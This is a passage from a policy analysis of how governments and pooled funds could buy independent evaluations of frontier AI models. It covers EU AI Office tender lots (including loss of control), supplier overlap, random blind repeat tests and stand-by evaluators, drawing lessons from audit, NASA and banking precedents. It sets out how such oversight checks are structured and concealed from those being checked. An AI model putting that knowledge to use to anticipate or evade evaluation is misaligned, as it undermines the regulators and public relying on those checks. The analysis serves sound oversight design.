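| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and audits of the fund |

The protected reserve is the most useful of these for duplicate checks. Developers would already have paid into it, so they couldn't refuse a repeat check because of the cost, and neither they nor the original evaluator could veto one.

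However, Kalkar and colleagues would release the reserve only when "documented risk and evidentiary triggers" justify it. An evaluator that overlooks a danger in good faith will usually deliver a clean, well-documented report, so nobody will have a reason to order a repeat. The administrator should therefore spend part of the reserve on repeating evaluations chosen at random.

Under the plan, the designation body would examine a random sample of evaluations and could demand further testing if it found an unsupported conclusion. But reading an evaluator's file works better for catching bad reasoning than for finding a danger the evaluator never looked for.

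Incident investigations could also use up the reserve that pays for random repeat evaluations. Suppose a fund pays for 100 evaluations costing one unit each and holds 20 units in reserve. If an investigation on the scale of the Hugging Face breach costs 15 units, the fund can repeat only five evaluations that year instead of 20. Keeping the money for random repeats in a separate account would prevent this.

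A single committee that makes every assignment could become a common cause of error. If its members all thought deception was the main danger, they might repeatedly choose IVOs that agreed with them. Fixed terms and recusal rules would help, and the administrator could fill some assignments by drawing lots among qualified bidders.

Kalkar and colleagues borrow most of their scheme from existing institutions. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. The PCAOB is a good precedent for collecting fees but not for assigning evaluators, because the companies still choose their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants, is a closer test of assignment.

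Another example, Meta's Oversight Board, shows the limits of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Board members have contracts with the trust instead of with Meta, but the board will need more money from Meta when the trust runs low.

Two of the plan's four authors work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and might apply for money from such a fund. This is a reason to let someone outside the field decide how much evaluation developers must buy, though it doesn't weaken the case for compulsory payment.

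### The earlier proposal for an industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a simpler AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. In both plans the fund, not the developer, selects and pays the evaluators, but they differ on most of the details:

| | Koivula and Tlaie, 2025 | Kalkar and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Developers agree to join | A law compels developers to pay |
| Contribution | For example, 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | A fee that depends on workload |
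| Administrator | An independent non-profit that takes input from industry and civil society | A separately governed part of the designation body |
| Choice of evaluator | By the fund, with rotation after a set period | By a committee, through rotation or competition |
| Money for repeat tests | No separate account | A protected reserve |

Koivula and Tlaie's plan would be much quicker to set up. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding by expanding its AI Safety Fund, which another non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran at first. They estimated that a 0.05% contribution would come to between $10 million and $50 million, apparently for each large company.

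A fixed percentage also gives the administrator little room to use fees to punish or reward individual developers. But the companies would argue over which data centre spending counts as spending on general-purpose AI, and a company that built fewer data centres would pay less even if it released more models. A fee linked to workload would match the cost of testing more closely.

The voluntary plan's biggest weakness is that the developers with the most to hide have the strongest incentive not to join. A developer that declined would save up to $50 million and avoid assessment by evaluators it didn't choose. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will offer lower premiums to companies with credible outside assessments, and that liability laws will give developers another reason to take part. They concede insurance will be hard to arrange because AI risks could affect the whole world at once.

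Still, a voluntary fund might be worth having while legislators argue. Developers could strengthen it by committing several years of money in advance, as Meta did with its trust, so that none of them could withdraw in response to a bad report. They could also reserve a fixed share for random repeats from the start, without waiting for legislation.

### The European Union's tender

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, went to the market in 2025 for help with enforcing the AI Act. It divided the work into six lots, or separate contracts, with a total value of €9.08 million. Bids closed on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The value of each lot comes from a procurement adviser, SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, and the suppliers mostly from their own announcements:

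| Lot | Subject | Value | Known suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, Epoch AI |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO and others |
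| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | – |

The European Commission's official notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, describes similar tasks for the first five lots. Suppliers hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and where to set thresholds. They build new tests that only the Commission has, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and reporting template, brief the AI Office on new developments, and carry out complex evaluations on request. The sixth lot provides software that can test agents across several kinds of risk.

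The notice divides the work into a separate lot for each risk and does not require a second supplier to repeat the tests. METR and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, both have contracts on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). But they may be doing different tasks within that area, since Epoch AI's usual work is quite different from METR's.

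The suppliers also overlap across lots. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit, leads the work on weapons and also attacks models as a subcontractor on manipulation. EquiStamp, an American testing company, is a subcontractor on weapons, and The Irish Times lists it with METR among the Commission's contractors. If FAR.AI lost key staff, work on two of the five risk areas could suffer at the same time.

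The notice sets no limit on how many lots one supplier may win. The Commission can set such a limit, as its Joint Research Centre did in a notice for a different tender, which restricts both how many lots a company may bid for and how many it may win (European Commission, 2026). But a limit on prime contractors alone would not cover FAR.AI's second role, which is as a subcontractor.

The notice also sets no specific rules on conflicts of interest, although EU procurement law generally lets the Commission reject a bidder whose other interests could harm its work. Several suppliers have relationships with the developers the AI Office regulates. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is studying OpenAI's largest training run. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and would like wider access at Anthropic.

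If the Commission excluded everyone with such ties, it would lose much of the expertise it needs. It could instead require an organisation to step aside when the AI Office examines a model that the organisation has already assessed for the developer. For example, if the AI Office wanted a biology test of GPT-6 Astra, FAR.AI could run it without SecureBio. The AI Office would then get a second opinion rather than have SecureBio check its own earlier assessment.

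Governments could also mistake one supplier's view for several. SecureBio (2026) describes the European contract as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SaferAI, SecureBio's partner on the European contract, has also worked for DSIT. If US and European officials both found a model safe using SecureBio's tests, their agreement would be weaker evidence of safety than if they had used independent tests.

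The EU comes closest to a duplicate check in cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. If the supplier for the second lot tested the same models without seeing ENISA's results, the Commission could compare the two sets of results. The AI Office should be able to judge a disagreement between them, because most of the more than 40 people in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

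The contracts run for about three years, so the €1.8 million for weapons is roughly €600,000 a year, which might pay for a few specialists. Hiring a second supplier for weapons and loss of control, the two most catastrophic risks, would add €3.6 million, or 40% of the tender's value. Repeating only the tests would cost much less, since the AI Office doesn't need two sets of workshops, templates and briefings.

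One part of the tender does make it easier to replace a supplier. The Commission will hold its own private tests and standard procedures, so it can pass them to another supplier if one leaves. A buyer that lets the evaluator keep these materials has to develop them again when it changes supplier.

### What happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed

In March 2002, American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing American listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

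More than 2,000 listed Andersen clients had to find another auditor, many of them while preparing their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission let companies that couldn't get an Andersen audit file unaudited accounts on time and supply audited ones later. The US Government Accountability Office traced the moves of roughly 1,100 former clients and found that almost nine in ten went to one of the four remaining big firms.

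Andersen's clients were able to replace it because four firms of similar size already had trained staff and nearby offices, and worked to the same accounting standards. Those firms could also hire Andersen's staff, and some clients followed their old audit team to its new employer. AI evaluation has hardly any of this spare capacity. If METR closed, its former staff would be the best candidates to replace it, and many of them might prefer a job at a developer.

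The collapse also made the remaining firms harder to punish. In 2005, KPMG admitted wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to a $456 million settlement instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought the fear of having only three big firms had influenced the decision. A regulator that relies on one AI evaluator would face the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues' designation body could revoke a careless IVO's status, but the threat would be credible only if another IVO could do the work.

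### NASA's second way home

In 2014, NASA deliberately hired two providers, Boeing and SpaceX, to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, under contracts worth up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion respectively. The companies built different capsules and launched them on different rockets, so a fault in one design was unlikely to ground both.

SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024 and had helium leaks and thruster failures on the way to the International Space Station. NASA decided to bring Starliner home empty. The two astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, more than nine months after leaving on a mission planned for about eight days.

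Having a second provider gave NASA a safe alternative, which is the strongest argument for paying two. But Boeing could not have replaced SpaceX between 2020 and 2024, despite having the larger contract. Paying a second provider gives the buyer a back-up only once that provider has done the job.

Even a proven back-up needs spare capacity. NASA used SpaceX's next scheduled flight and removed two astronauts from its crew to make room. An AI evaluator that is cleared to take over but has committed all its staff to other clients would similarly have to displace other work. The buyer should therefore reserve staff time as well as access.

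Both capsules could dock at the station, but the companies' spacesuits were not interchangeable, so the astronauts needed SpaceX suits for the journey home. Two AI evaluators could have a similar problem if one stored transcripts in a format the other's software couldn't read.

Dependence on a single provider also gives that provider's owner leverage. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would immediately begin decommissioning its capsule. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American capsule ready.

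### European banks' exit plans

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. For each such supplier, a firm must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently, identify alternatives and work out how to transfer the service and the data.

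The contract must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves to another supplier. If the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract ends, the firm must be able to get its data back in an accessible format.

Before a firm signs a contract, DORA requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other important services. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. DORA does not cap any supplier's share, so a bank can decide that relying on one cloud company is acceptable.

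A bank knows much more about its own contracts than about its competitors'. Likewise, each of Irregular's clients could have decided that Irregular was safe to use without realising that three rivals had done the same. European financial supervisors therefore look at the whole market and directly oversee suppliers that they consider critical to it. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. To do the same, an AI regulator would need a register of the evaluators, testing platforms and graders that each developer uses.

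### Writing a stand-by provider into the contract

A stand-by provider should regularly renew its security clearance, confidentiality agreement and computer accounts so that they are still valid in an emergency.

Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to the figure Kalkar and colleagues use. If an evaluator drops out and a replacement needs five months to start from nothing, a developer would release two or three models without that check. If a stand-by evaluator can start in three weeks, the average falls to about a third of a model. Assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator drops out in any year, the stand-by prevents about 0.2 unchecked releases a year, or one every five years. If keeping the stand-by ready costs €60,000 a year, each unchecked release prevented would cost about €280,000.

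Paying an evaluator to stand by may be good value for a biology test, but not for a test of whether a model flatters its users. The buyer can get more for its money by having the stand-by evaluator repeat a few evaluations each year. The evaluator's staff would then stay familiar with the models, and the buyer would find out whether the staff can do the work.

The buyer should own the test questions, scoring guides, transcripts and records of every change, or at least have the right to give them to a successor. The stand-by provider can then compare new results with old ones, but it should use its own tests for blind repeats.

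Developers and evaluators need different notice terms. A developer should not be able to end an evaluation because it dislikes the early results. A public buyer might require an evaluator to give three months' notice before leaving for commercial reasons, but an evaluator should be able to resign at once, and explain why, if a developer is hiding evidence. It would still have to hand over its records so that the next evaluator could continue the work.

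The buyer should have the right to end the contract once a developer acquires at least 5% of the evaluator's shares, a board seat or special access to its information. During the handover, nobody connected with that developer should be able to see other developers' data.

If a developer buys a stake in an evaluator, the evaluator's contract should not end automatically. Otherwise a developer could get rid of a troublesome evaluator by buying a small stake in it. For the same reason, a regulator or pooled fund should hold the right to terminate whenever possible. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, for example, a right to dismiss Goodfire would give OpenAI no protection.

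### An illustrative tender

Suppose a public fund wants outsiders to check every major release for four risks. One assessment of all four costs 4 units, so having two teams assess everything costs 8. Repeating a random 25% costs only 5. The fund hires three providers, each of which may be a group of specialists, and assigns the work like this:

| Risk | First assessment | Blind repeat of 25% |
|---|---|---|
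| Biological and chemical weapons | Provider A | Provider B |
| Hacking | Provider B | Provider C |
| Deception and loss of control | Provider C | Provider B |
| Manipulation of users | Provider A | Provider C |

No provider may receive more than 40% of the money. Provider A earns 2 of the 5 units, which is exactly the limit, and the others earn 1.5 each. Work as a subcontractor counts toward the cap, so a firm can't exceed it unnoticed by taking small roles in several bids.

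If Provider A collapsed, B and C would already have clearance and experience in its two areas. They could take over the first assessments and continue the repeats, but each would have to do two-thirds more work. The contract should therefore require them to name extra staff in advance. If the fund can't find enough competent bidders for one risk, it could exceed the cap for a year and publish the reason.

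Each bidder must disclose its owners, traced through every holding company to the people or institutions that ultimately control it. Many countries already keep registers of such owners, but usually only of those with more than 25%. The fund would set the threshold at 5%, similar to the EU's limit on cross-ownership of rating agencies, and would also ask bidders to name their major donors, developer clients, testing platforms and grading models. Two bidders with a common controlling owner would count as one provider. Two that rented the same platform could both win only if one of them used a different platform for the repeat tests.

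The fund would also choose the providers as a set. Suppose it tests three bidders on 100 planted faults. The first misses 10, the second 12 and the third 20, so scoring each bid separately would favour the first two. But if the first and second miss 7 of the same faults, and the first and third only 3, the first and third are the better pair. DSIT marked bids on quality, price and social value, with no separate category for how well providers cover each other's misses. A buyer could add one, for example by giving 20% of the marks for finding problems that the other winners miss.

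The fund would give each assessment a 25% chance of a blind repeat and not tell the first team if it was selected. The second team would use its own methods and submit its report before seeing the first team's. The developer would have to prepare two sets of accounts for every assessment, so that the setup didn't reveal which ones the fund had selected. The developer would notice the second team's queries once testing began, but by then both teams would have the same access.

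If five assessments are faulty, the chance that the fund repeats at least one is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). If only one is faulty, the chance is 25%. A repeat exposes a fault only if the second team notices what the first one missed. If the second team overlooks 37% of those problems, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, the chance of exposing at least one of the five faults falls to 58%. Random repeats therefore work well for discovering that a provider is unreliable, but give any particular release little protection.

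For the same 5 units, the fund could do better by repeating half of the weapons assessments, which matter most, and a sixth of the others. Assessments in less dangerous areas should keep some chance of being repeated, or their evaluators would know that nobody was checking.

The tender should specify who must explain any conflict between two reports, by when, and what happens to the release in the meantime. A private fund would need the developer's agreement or a regulator's help to settle the last point, whereas the European Commission can ask a developer under the AI Act to reduce a risk or restrict a model.

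### Which clauses have a track record

| Clause | Failure it addresses | Where anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns evaluators | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Gujarat, in a randomised experiment |
| Random blind repeats | Careless or dishonest work | Gujarat, where unannounced visits repeated 20% of readings |
| Cap on each provider's share | One provider's collapse or dominance | Some EU tenders limit awards |
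| Disclosure of final owners | Shared control | Public registers and EU rules for rating agencies |
| Marks for different methods | Shared blind spots | Only experiments with software and AI models |
| Ready stand-by provider | A gap in testing | NASA's two crew providers |
| Transferable records and a transition period | A slow handover | DORA's rules for financial firms |
| Right to terminate after a change of ownership | A developer buying into an evaluator | Ordinary commercial contracts |
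| Protected reserve | No money for repeats or investigations | Proposed for AI but not yet tried |

Only the rules on assigning evaluators and repeating checks have support from a controlled experiment, and it did not test either rule alone. Caps and ownership registers are easy to enforce, but their use in other markets is weak evidence that they make checkers more accurate. NASA's experience is a single case in which the back-up clearly worked, though slowly.

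The back-up clauses would be fairly easy to test in AI, because a buyer doesn't have to wait for an evaluator to fail. The AI Office could give a stand-by team the records of a finished assessment, forbid it to contact the original evaluators, and measure how long the team takes to reproduce the main results. If the team needed two months, the replacement plan would be too slow to keep up with model releases.
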